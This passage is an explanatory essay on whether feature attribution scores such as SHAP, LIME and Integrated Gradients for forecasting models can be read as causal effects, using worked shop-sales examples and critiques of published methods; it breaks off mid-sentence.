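# Can feature attributions for forecasting models be read as causal effects?

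## What does an explanation of a forecast contain, and what would make it causal?

A forecasting model uses available data to estimate a future value, such as a shop's sales next Friday. Older statistical models often consist of a few readable equations. Many newer ones, such as large collections of decision trees or neural networks, have too many parameters for anyone to see why one forecast came out high and another low. Feature attribution methods are a popular remedy. They divide a single forecast among the model's inputs and give each input a number, called its attribution score. For example, if Friday's forecast is 32 units higher than an ordinary day's, the method might attribute 20 of those units to a promotion and 12 to strong sales the week before.

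Even a perfect attribution of the forecast to its inputs doesn't establish that the promotion will sell 20 extra units, or that strong sales one week cause strong sales the next. Both are causal claims, though readers can easily infer them from the attributions.

### From a series to a row of inputs

Most general-purpose machine-learning models take a row of numbers and return a number, so forecasters must first turn the history of the series into rows. The quantity to forecast is the outcome, written y(t) for day t. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for explaining any forecasting model, lists seven families of inputs that can be computed from a series and its dates. These inputs include recent values, values from the same point in earlier seasons, the maximum or average over a recent window, date features such as the weekday and whether the year is a leap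 year, and holiday flags. Forecasters often add outside series such as discounts and weather.

A lagged outcome is an earlier value of the outcome, such as sales seven days ago. A calendar input comes from the date alone. Inputs such as price, promotion and temperature are drivers, which can also be lagged. Nixtla, a forecasting-software company, gives the example of a model that receives both a product's current price and its price a week earlier. A forecast for Friday may need a driver's value on Friday. A shop knows its own promotion plan in advance but not the temperature, so the temperature input for Friday is itself a forecast. The formal list of inputs in *Asymmetric Shapley Values*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, separates drivers known only up to the present from those known ahead, and adds fixed attributes such as first or second class on a train.

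The rows get long quickly. Darts' *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for an open-source forecasting library, predicts Zurich's electricity consumption for the next 24 hours. Its linear model takes 72 numbers, made up of the previous 24 hourly values and the hour and weekday of each hour ahead. The lagged outcomes receive most of the attribution. scikit-learn's *Lagged features for time series forecasting* uses much the same method for bike-sharing demand.

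Each training row pairs the inputs with the outcome that followed, and the fitting procedure searches for a function f whose predictions are close to those outcomes on average. The procedure does not distinguish an input that affects the outcome from one that is only correlated with it.

### How the scores arise

The methods here are local, meaning they explain one forecast at a time. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods all explain a forecast with a starting value and one score per input, which add up to the forecast or approximate it. They proposed SHAP, now the best-known framework of this kind, which uses Shapley values as the scores.

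Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Write v(S) for the profit when only the group S comes to work, and D for the whole staff. Employee i then receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

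The bracket is the extra profit that i adds by joining a group. The fraction is the chance that exactly this group arrives before i if everyone arrives in random order. So the score is i's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. For a forecast, the inputs are the employees and the model's output is the profit. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once v is fixed, these are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the forecast, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when a change in the model raises or preserves that input's contribution to every group.

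A model cannot run with only some of its inputs, so the method has to replace the missing ones. The replacements come from a baseline, which is either a single reference input or a distribution of inputs. When the baseline is a distribution, marginal Shapley values use replacements drawn without regard to the values of the inputs that are present, while conditional Shapley values use replacements drawn to be consistent with those values.

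The choice of baseline can change how credit is divided among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) considers a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. For example, a shop might sell one unit if it is open and its shelf is full, and nothing otherwise. If the baseline is a closed shop with an empty shelf, each input gets a score of one half. If the baseline is an open shop with an empty shelf, the full shelf gets all the credit and being open gets none. The model and the forecast are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is a mistake.

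Linear models make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d and that the baseline value of input i is b_i. Moving input i from b_i to x_i changes the output by β_i(x_i − b_i), whatever the other inputs happen to be. Every bracket in the Shapley formula is then the same number, and so is their average:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-b_i).$$

The score is the coefficient times the difference between the input and its baseline. Lundberg and Lee give this result with the input's mean as the baseline, assuming that the inputs are independent of one another. Chen and colleagues point out that the more familiar product, coefficient times value, implicitly uses a baseline of zero. If a shop's sales last week were 120 and their coefficient is 0.6, the score is 12 against a baseline of 100, the shop's ordinary sales, and 72 against a baseline of no sales.

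LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), computes its scores differently. It makes many altered copies of the case being explained, each with a random selection of its components switched off, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. The choice of weights is a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee showed that this kind of regression reproduces Shapley values with a different set of weights, but not with LIME's own.

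Gradient methods need a differentiable model, typically a neural network. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes for a small increase in that input, so gradient times input is the natural counterpart of coefficient times value. Gradient times input fails where the function levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than it would be at an input of 0. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the difference between the input and its baseline value. The scores then sum to the difference between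 the forecast and the baseline forecast, and in a linear model they reduce to the formula above.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently for the same prediction. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Forecasting software offers both methods. Nixtla's *Explainability for Deep Learning Forecasting Models* uses Integrated Gradients by default, with an all-zero input as the baseline, and lists Shapley sampling as a much slower alternative.

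### What "causal" adds

Umbrellas in the street at eight in the morning are a good sign that the pavements will be wet at noon, but handing out umbrellas on a clear day leaves the pavements dry. Handing them out is an intervention, an outside action that sets a quantity to some value and overrides whatever would otherwise have set it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave interventions their own notation, the do-operator. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y in the cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when somebody makes X equal x. Ordinary forecasting needs only E[Y | X = x]. A causal effect is the difference in E[Y | do(X = x)] between two values of x.

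In a causal graph, each node is a quantity, and an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y while the other quantities in the graph are held fixed. Intervening on X removes the arrows into X and leaves the rest unchanged. In the umbrella example, arrows run from the approaching weather to both the umbrellas and the pavements, but no arrow connects the umbrellas and the pavements.

The weather here is a confounder, a common cause of an input and the outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give a business example in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated data so that the true effects are known. Their model predicts a higher chance of subscription renewal for customers who report more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. But customers who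 badly need the product both report more bugs and renew more often, and the model has no measure of need. Bug reports are still useful for predicting renewal, but they would seriously mislead an engineering department that took them as a cause of it.

A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. In the same simulation, a sales call leads to further interactions with the customer, which make renewal more likely. The call's direct effect is its effect when the interactions and everything else in between are held fixed, while its total effect includes what passes through them. A rough calculation from the published code shows that one call adds 0.005 directly, 0.015 through the extra interaction and 0.018 by raising the customer's need for the product, on the scale that feeds into the renewal probability (before a common scaling). The total effect, about 0.038, is more than seven times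 the direct one. Someone deciding whether to make the call wants to know the total effect, which the coefficient on calls would not give if the model also included interactions and need.

### Effect on the forecast, effect on the outcome

"The effect of the promotion" can mean its effect on the forecast or its effect on actual sales. Anyone with access to the model can find the effect on the forecast in a second by changing the promotion entry from 0 to 1, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. The effect on sales is the difference between what would be sold with the promotion and without it. That depends on how customers behave, so rerunning the model cannot determine it. Chen and colleagues make this distinction for marginal Shapley values, which they connect with interventions on "the feature values in the computer" and explicitly not on the real quantities those values represent.

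An attribution is easy to distinguish from a causal effect when the input could not plausibly cause the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it correctly described the classifier, but it was not evidence that writing "Posting" affects a person's faith. The distinction is harder to see with price and promotion, because a causal reading is plausible and sometimes true.

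Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attribution as causal analysis, but they define a causal feature effect as the change in the *prediction* under an outside intervention. An effect defined this way does not establish how the intervention would change the outcome itself.

Software documentation often moves from effects on the forecast to effects on sales within a sentence, without comment. AWS's *Forecast Explainability*, the guide to a forecasting service now closed to new customers, uses "impact scores" to measure how much each attribute raises or lowers forecast values. In the example that follows, an item's colour has "a high impact on sales", and in a later one a retailer wants to know how a promotion "impacts sales" at a given store. The normalised score, which AWS scales to lie between −1 and 1, is not in units of sales. Anaplan, which sells business-planning software, makes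 the same change in its help pages. It introduces the relative impact of inputs on prediction results, then offers to show whether oil prices or promotions have "a greater sales impact".

Raykar and colleagues want an explanation to answer, among other questions, what happens to the sales forecast "if I offer a discount of 60%". As worded, the question is about the forecast, but offering a discount is an action in the shop, and a manager who asks this presumably wants to know how it would affect sales.

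Other vendors make claims closer to what attributions can support. In a retail example from Nixtla, the explanation starts from 91.85 units, adds 0.21 for price and 0.55 for a planned promotion, and subtracts 0.59 for temperature, giving a forecast of 92.01 after rounding. Nixtla describes this as how the model "combined the available inputs", and explains a contribution of +2 as two more units in the model's forecast. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* describes a method that compares forecasts with counterfactual ones, for instance by switching an advertising flag from true to false, but warns that attributions "can't detect any fundamental relationships in the data". Google Cloud claims only that a strong score shows that the model uses an input.

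Researchers can have better reasons than vendors for wanting attributions to describe more than the model. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) trained a neural network on stock returns and order flow, and used the Shapley scores of the lagged inputs to find "candidate structural relations" in the market. They checked the patterns against averages taken directly from the data and found close qualitative agreement, then built a simpler model that forecasts about as well as the network. This is decent evidence that the network picked up real regularities. But the relations are still only candidates, because those averages are conditional expectations, E[Y | X = x], and agreement with them doesn't show what would happen if a trader intervened.

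### One shop, two possible worlds

Scores can be compared exactly with effects in a small example. A shop wants to forecast its daily sales, y(t), from three inputs: sales a week earlier, y(t−7); today's promotion, p(t), which is 1 on promotion days and 0 otherwise; and the promotion a week earlier, p(t−7). The shop picks its promotion days at random, so nothing that affects sales also affects the choice of day.

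In World A, past sales cause sales, as they might if buyers tell their neighbours:

y(t) = 40 + 0.6·y(t−7) + 20·p(t) + noise.

In World B they do not. Sales depend on local demand u(t), which the shop never observes:

y(t) = u(t) + 20·p(t) + noise.

Demand has a mean of 100 and a variance of 80, and its values one week apart have a correlation of 0.75. The noise in World B has a variance of 20. In World A's causal graph, an arrow runs from y(t−7) to y(t). In World B's graph, persistent demand affects both y(t−7) and y(t), and there is no arrow from one to the other.

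With plenty of data from either world, we can fit a linear forecaster by minimizing the average squared error. In both worlds the constant is 40, and the coefficients of y(t−7) and p(t) are 0.6 and 20. The coefficient of p(t−7) is 0 in World A and −12 in World B. The table applies the linear score to a promotion day that comes one week after another promotion day, when the shop sold 120 units. The baseline is a day without a promotion, one week after a day with sales of 100 and no promotion.

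| Input | Value | Baseline | World A: coefficient | World A: score | World B: coefficient | World B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales a week earlier, y(t−7) | 120 | 100 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Promotion today, p(t) | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Promotion a week earlier, p(t−7) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Forecast (baseline forecast: 100) | | | | 132 | | 120 |

If there had been no promotion a week earlier and the shop had still sold 120 units, the forecast would be 132 in both worlds, with the same three scores of 12, 20 and 0.

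## Is the score an effect on the forecast?

Entering 120 instead of 100 for last week's sales raises the shop's forecast by 12 units in both World A and World B, because the forecaster is a function whose inputs determine its output. Some attribution scores, but not all, measure this kind of effect on the forecast, whether or not they reveal anything about sales. Even when a score does measure an effect on the forecast, it is often not the effect readers have in mind.

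### Real quantities and the numbers fed in

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give the standard defence of the claim in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a real feature of an object from the number that the model receives, although the two normally have the same value. In the shop, the real feature is the number of units that customers bought last Friday, and the model receives the spreadsheet entry for those sales. The sales normally determine the entry, but intervening on the model's input overwrites the entry without changing the sales.

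Suppose that someone overwrites a group S of the inputs with the values x_S and leaves the others alone. The other inputs still come from the real features. Overwriting one entry changes nothing that happened in the shop, so it cannot change what arrives in the other entries. They keep their usual joint distribution, including the correlations among themselves, but they no longer have any correlation with the overwritten ones. The average output is therefore

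$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

where S̄ stands for the inputs outside S. The right-hand side is exactly what marginal Shapley values use for v(S), since they draw absent inputs without regard to the present ones. For this reason many researchers call them "interventional" Shapley values, a name that invites misunderstanding, because the intervention happens in the spreadsheet. Conditional Shapley values use E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] instead, the average forecast over the real cases in which those inputs happen to have those values.

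The only causal knowledge the argument requires is that the inputs cause the output. Janzing and colleagues say that it leaves open how the real features affect one another, and their Y is the model's output rather than anything outside the computer. The argument therefore holds in any world, so it can't be used to distinguish World A from World B. It also covers only direct effects on the output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that marginal scores leave out indirect effects.

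### A score for an input that the model never uses

The difference between the two kinds of score is easiest to see in a model that doesn't use one of its inputs. Janzing and colleagues give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which doesn't use x₂. The two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Known inputs | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
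| x₂ only | x₂, which equals x₁ | 1/2 |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

In the conditional column, x₂ contributes x₁ − 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both inputs are 1. In the marginal column, x₂ contributes nothing in either order, so it scores 0. Only the marginal score can be an effect on the forecast, because changing x₂ never changes the output.

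This does not violate Shapley's rule that an irrelevant player gets nothing. The rule applies to players in the game v, and x₂ is relevant in the conditional game because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The axioms guarantee a fair division of v, but not that v describes how f works.

The same thing happens in the shop. Suppose it runs promotions on one day in five. In World A, where the model gives last week's promotion a coefficient of 0, sales then average 110 overall, 126 on promotion days and 106 on other days. The next table gives the attributions for the same forecast of 132, but uses all days as the baseline instead of a single quiet day.

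| Input | Entry | Marginal score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales a week earlier | 120 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Promotion today | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Promotion a week earlier | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Total (132 − 110) | | 22 | 22 |

The conditional method gives last week's promotion a score of 4.8, four times the score for last week's sales, although deleting the promotion from the spreadsheet would leave the forecast at 132. The promotion gets this score because someone who didn't know last week's sales would expect higher sales today if they learned there had been a promotion. Sales of 120 are slightly low for a week with a promotion, so their score falls from 6 to 1.2.

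Janzing and colleagues also tested marginal and conditional scores on linear models, some with simulated inputs and some with smartphone motion data, and the marginal scores had smaller errors. This is weaker evidence for marginal scores than it seems, because they defined the correct score as the coefficient times the input's difference from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value in a linear model. The tests therefore measure how far conditional scores are from marginal ones, and the reason to prefer marginal scores is still the argument about interventions.

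A chart labelled "SHAP values" may be based on either conditional or marginal expectations, and a reader who wants effects on the forecast has to find out which. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated them with marginal ones because these are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong. According to Sarpong and Commey, the version of SHAP for decision trees offers both kinds, one using the training data's path through the trees and the other marginal.

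### True to the model or true to the data

One reason to give credit to an unused input is that a model can depend on information without depending on the column that most obviously contains it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty for relying on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, presumably because other inputs stood in for sex. The marginal score for sex, averaged over people, fell to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks remained similar. An auditor who looked only at the marginal score would conclude that the predictions no longer depended on information about sex.

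Frye and colleagues make a good case that conditional values measure dependence on an input's information content. As a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, the conditional v(S) approaches the best possible prediction from the inputs in S alone. They tested this connection on survey data about drug use, with ten yes-or-no inputs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of inputs and calculated how much accuracy each input added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the single forest that used all ten. Conditional scores are therefore a reasonable measure of predictive value, but an input can help predict an outcome without causing it, as umbrellas do with rain.

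In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include both of SHAP's inventors, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the application. For a bank's customers, they recommend marginal scores. They fitted a logistic regression to loan records, ranked each applicant's inputs by each type of score, and reset the inputs to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For biology, they recommend conditional scores, which spread credit among correlated inputs. Using real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response as the sum of the expression levels of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest.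 Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score.

The advantage of conditional scores in the second experiment does not show that they are better at finding causes, because the simulation contained no hidden confounders and the scores only had to put candidate genes in a useful order. Marginal scores also did about as well when the researchers replaced the Lasso with a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional scores required six hours of preparation.

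Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects this division of labour and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed". Take a linear model with two standardised inputs whose correlation is ρ. The conditional score of the first is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),$$

which is not zero when β₁ = 0. Rozenfeld shows that it equals the average of two other scores, one computed as if x₁ caused x₂ and one as if x₂ caused x₁. So anyone who reads a conditional score as causal has, in effect, turned a correlation into two causal links, at least one of which is usually fictitious. This is a strong objection to the causal reading. It has much less force against Frye and colleagues' reading, because predictive information really does flow both ways along a correlation.

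Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find neither marginal nor conditional scores satisfactory and call the choice a "catch-22". Marginal scores depend on how the model behaves for input combinations that never occur in real data. Conditional scores require a model of how every subset of inputs relates to the rest, and they change when someone adds a redundant column. In the example with two identical inputs, each scores a quarter when both are 1. Adding a third copy to the explanation lowers each score to a sixth, although the function and its output stay the same. A forecaster with both a weekday column and a weekend flag faces a milder version of this problem.

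Those who replied accept most of these facts but dispute their importance. Chen and colleagues answer that having two definitions for two purposes is not a defect in Shapley values. Rozenfeld regards the off-support problem as a practical matter of sparse data and poor extrapolation, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a variant to address it. On the narrower question of effects on the forecast, I think Janzing and colleagues are clearly right, because a method that assigns credit to entries that cannot change the output isn't measuring such effects.

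### One score, many changes

Marginal scores do come from interventions on the model, but usually from a large number of them. Suppose that a different forecaster has two inputs, a promotion and a flag for hot weather, and produces these forecasts:

| | No promotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 110 |
| Hot day | 120 | 160 |

On a hot promotion day, the forecast is 60 above the baseline of an ordinary day without a promotion. Switching on the promotion adds 10 if the hot-weather flag is off and 40 if it is on. The promotion's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 25, and the hot weather gets the other 35. No single change to the promotion entry moves the forecast by 25. If a manager cancels the promotion in the spreadsheet and leaves the hot-weather flag on, the forecast will fall by 40.

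Sarpong and Commey interpret a marginal Shapley value as how much the prediction would change "if I forced feature i to take its baseline value". In this example, forcing the feature to its baseline lowers the prediction by 40, but the score is 25. Their interpretation is correct if the model has no interactions, meaning its output is a sum of separate functions of each input. With d inputs, the score averages over 2^(d−1) groups of other inputs, and a baseline distribution adds another average within each group.

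Averages can also cancel. Change the 160 in the table to 110, so that the promotion adds 10 on ordinary days and subtracts 10 on hot ones, and its score is zero on a day when deleting it would raise the forecast by 10. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which an input of paramount importance to a prediction scores zero, while an irrelevant one gets the largest score. ("Irrelevant" there means that the input plays no part in explaining the prediction or in finding small changes that would reverse it.)

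Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1, the output is 10 and each input scores 5, but adding one unit to x₁ raises the output by 1, while adding one unit to x₂ raises it by 10. Scores can also mislead when a model has only one input. For f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x scores +2. The function is at its maximum there, so increasing x would lower the output, even though someone might read the positive score as a reason to increase it.

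In Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, following the scores lowered the predicted risk. But they measured the log odds from a logistic regression, which is linear in that quantity, and this problem doesn't arise in linear models. The experiment shows that marginal scores are better than conditional ones for guiding changes to a linear model's inputs, but it doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues' examples.

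*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up and which treat each input separately when the model does. Consider any two ways a model might respond to small changes in an input, such as rising or falling. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses only the score can guarantee to distinguish them better than random guessing. The proof relies on the baseline, which makes the score depend on the model's output far from the case at hand. Changing the model there can give the score any desired value without altering the response near the case.

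A guarantee over all models is a demanding standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether scores showed which way to move an input and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Part of the failure probably comes from the direction test, which treated a high score as a reason to increase the input. That rule fails even for a linear model. In the shop example, last week's sales of 80 would score −12 against a baseline of 100, although a larger entry would raise the forecast. None of the datasets involved forecasting, and the scores should do better on a nearly linear forecaster. Still, the results are a good reason to rerun a complicated model, when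 possible, rather than guess its response from its scores.

### A treatment effect on the model

At least one explanation method for time series describes its scores as causal effects. ShapeX, introduced in *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), explains classifiers, which assign a whole series to a category, such as normal or abnormal heartbeats. It finds segments with characteristic shapes and treats each as a player in a Shapley game. It removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between the segment's two ends. The paper argues that the resulting Shapley value equals a "model-level" conditional average treatment effect. In medicine, a conditional average treatment effect is the average difference a treatment makes among patients who share certain characteristics. In ShapeX, the treatment is keeping the segment rather than removing it, the shared characteristics are the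 other segments present, and the outcome is the classifier's prediction.

Huang and colleagues state that the effect concerns the prediction and not the true outcome. This is a larger concession than the term "model-level" suggests, because it removes from the claim everything a doctor would normally mean by a treatment effect. What remains is Janzing and colleagues' point in different words. Even for the model's predictions, a Shapley value is only loosely equivalent to a conditional effect. A conditional effect holds the context fixed, whereas a Shapley value averages over contexts, as it did with the promotion on hot and ordinary days. The equality also requires every combination of segments, but to save time ShapeX considers only segments connected to the one it is scoring.

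The experiments support the modest version, that the scores show what the classifier relies on. Across 112 datasets, ShapeX had the best average results in a test that masks the lowest-scoring points and checks how well the classifier still performs. In a case study of bone outlines, though, the paper treats high scores around the growth plate as evidence of "a causal structure", because that region determines the bone's category. That causal knowledge comes from anatomy. The scores show that the classifier uses the same region, which is reassuring but is a different finding.

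### Using scores to check a forecaster

A nonzero marginal score shows that the model uses the input, which is useful for debugging. Suppose Friday's forecast is absurdly low and the scores attribute most of the shortfall to last week's sales. An analyst checks that entry and finds a zero, recorded because the till was broken. Replacing the zero and rerunning the model will show how much the error lowered the forecast. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores an input, because contributions can cancel.

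Scores can also predict the model's response exactly if the model is linear or otherwise free of interactions, but they become less reliable as interactions grow. For a specific question, such as what the forecast would be without the promotion, rerunning the model once gives the answer. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a fairly smooth model responds noticeably to small changes in any of ten inputs. That many runs is often practical for a sales forecaster.

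Neither use requires or provides knowledge of what drives sales. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several ways an input can be irrelevant. An input is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, and causally irrelevant if intervening on the real quantity would not change the distribution of the outcome. Neither kind of irrelevance implies the other. In World B of the shop example, last week's sales move the forecast but have no effect on today's sales. In World A, changing the entry for last week's promotion does not change the forecast, yet the promotion itself raised last week's sales by 20 units and, through them, today's by 12.

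## What if the lags cannot vary separately?

An input's effect on the forecast is easiest to interpret when that input could have been different while the others stayed the same. For example, a shop can run the same promotion in hot or cold weather. But if last Friday's sales had been different, last week's average and the inputs to several later forecasts would have been different too.

### One day's sales in several entries

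Suppose that the shop's forecaster uses sales seven days ago and m(t), the mean of the past seven days' sales:

$$\hat y(t)=10+0.4\,y(t-7)+0.5\,m(t).$$

If the shop sold 100 units every day last week, the forecast is 100. Suppose instead it sold 170 units seven days ago and 100 on each day since. Changing only the entry for y(t−7) gives a forecast of 128. But the seven-day mean also rises to 110, and entering that as well raises the forecast to 133.

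With the ordinary week as the baseline, the lag has a score of 28 and the mean has a score of 5. Each score is the correct effect of changing one entry, but neither shows that the extra sales seven days ago account for all 33 units.

A row with y(t−7) = 170 and a mean of 100 can occur if the other six days sold 70 fewer units between them. But if the forecaster also receives those six days' sales, and each entry is 100, no history could produce the row. This makes it an off-support input, a combination of values that never occurs in real data.

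The same sales also appear in later rows. In a forecaster with daily lags, Friday's sales are y(t−1) in Saturday's row, y(t−2) in Sunday's and y(t−7) in next Friday's, and they enter the seven-day mean in all seven rows. Correcting Friday's sales record can therefore change seven forecasts, whereas overwriting an entry in one row changes only that row's forecast.

Lags can be hard to separate even when no formula connects them. Electricity demand at three o'clock is usually close to demand at two, so replacing one value at random produces a jump that rarely occurs on a real grid. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) list such jumps among the unrealistic inputs that independent sampling creates, along with temperatures of 30°C in winter. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo,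 Cappelli and colleagues (2026) use two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 to show that shuffling one creates many points far from the original data. They note that SHAP has the same problem.

A linear model extends its line to these points, but more flexible models can behave erratically there. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives an example in which the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is correlated with x₁ but has no influence on the outcome. The real data lie close to a diagonal line, but shuffling spreads the points across the whole square around it. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts poorly in the corners that contain no real data, and this makes x₂ look more important than it is. The forest's output does change at those points, so the method measures an effect on the forecast, but mostly for inputs the forest will never receive in use.

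### Two models that agree on all real data

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, tests how attribution methods handle connected lags. Each of its models forecasts the third value of a series from the first two, x(1) and x(2). In the first scenario, x(1) affects x(2) through x(2) = δx(1) + ε, where ε is random noise, and there are two models:

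$$f_1=\beta x^{(2)},\qquad f_2=\beta x^{(2)}+\gamma x^{(1)}.$$

The model f₁ ignores x(1), which can be connected with the forecast only through x(2). The model f₂ also uses x(1) directly. In the second scenario there is no noise, so x(2) always equals δx(1), and the preprint compares f₁ with a third model:

$$f_3=\beta x^{(2)}+\gamma\,(x^{(2)}-\delta x^{(1)}).$$

The bracket is zero for every real input, so f₃ and f₁ always make the same forecast.

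The preprint proposes two conditions for a good score. "On-manifold evaluation" means the score depends only on how the model behaves on inputs that can occur, so f₁ and f₃ must receive the same scores. "Conditional separation" means an input scores zero if it adds no information about the model's output given the other inputs. By these standards, x(1) should score zero under f₁ and f₃ but not under f₂. The table gives the average size of x(1)'s score for each method.

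| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should not be 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient; SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients; its temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT; FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

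KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate marginal Shapley values, assigns x(1) an attribution of zero under f₁ and 0.42 under f₂, so it distinguishes a lag that the model uses from one that matters only through another lag. All the gradient methods also make this distinction, and fail only on f₃. These results are hard to reconcile with the preprint's broader claim that existing methods "conflate direct temporal dependencies with mediated ones".

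The discrepancy comes from the proof, which treats a method's score as the average size of E[f | x(1)] − E[f]. For f₁ this is |βδ| times the average distance of x(1) from its mean, and for f₂ it is |βδ + γ| times the same distance. These are equal when γ = −2βδ, so the two models can have the same score. But E[f | x(1)] is a conditional expectation, whereas KernelSHAP uses marginal expectations, which assign zero to an input the model doesn't use. The preprint applies its argument to both marginal and conditional Shapley values, but the argument holds only for conditional ones. Under f₁, the conditional Shapley value of x(1) is βδ/2 times its distance from its mean.

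Some of the other verdicts are fragile because the preprint counts any score above zero as a detected link. TS-MULE's 0.01 under f₁ is therefore a failure and Dynamask's 0.01 under f₂ is a success, but a slightly higher threshold would reverse both. WinIT and FIT replace a missing value with one that fits the rest of the series. They pass on f₁ and f₃ but miss the real link in f₂, the same results a method that always returned zero would get.

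The result for f₃ is more robust, since every method that detects the link in f₂ with a score above 0.01 also reports one in f₃. The nonzero score is correct as an effect on the forecast, because raising x(1) by one unit with x(2) fixed changes the output of f₃ by −γδ. It is misleading only to someone who wants to know how the forecaster behaves on real series, where that response never occurs.

Conditional separation has its own problem in the noiseless scenario. Because x(2) can be calculated from x(1), it adds no further information and must score zero too. No input then gets credit for the forecast's variation from case to case.

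Although f₃ looks contrived, the shop could easily end up with a forecaster like it. Suppose that the model receives all seven daily lags as well as their mean, and has these coefficients:

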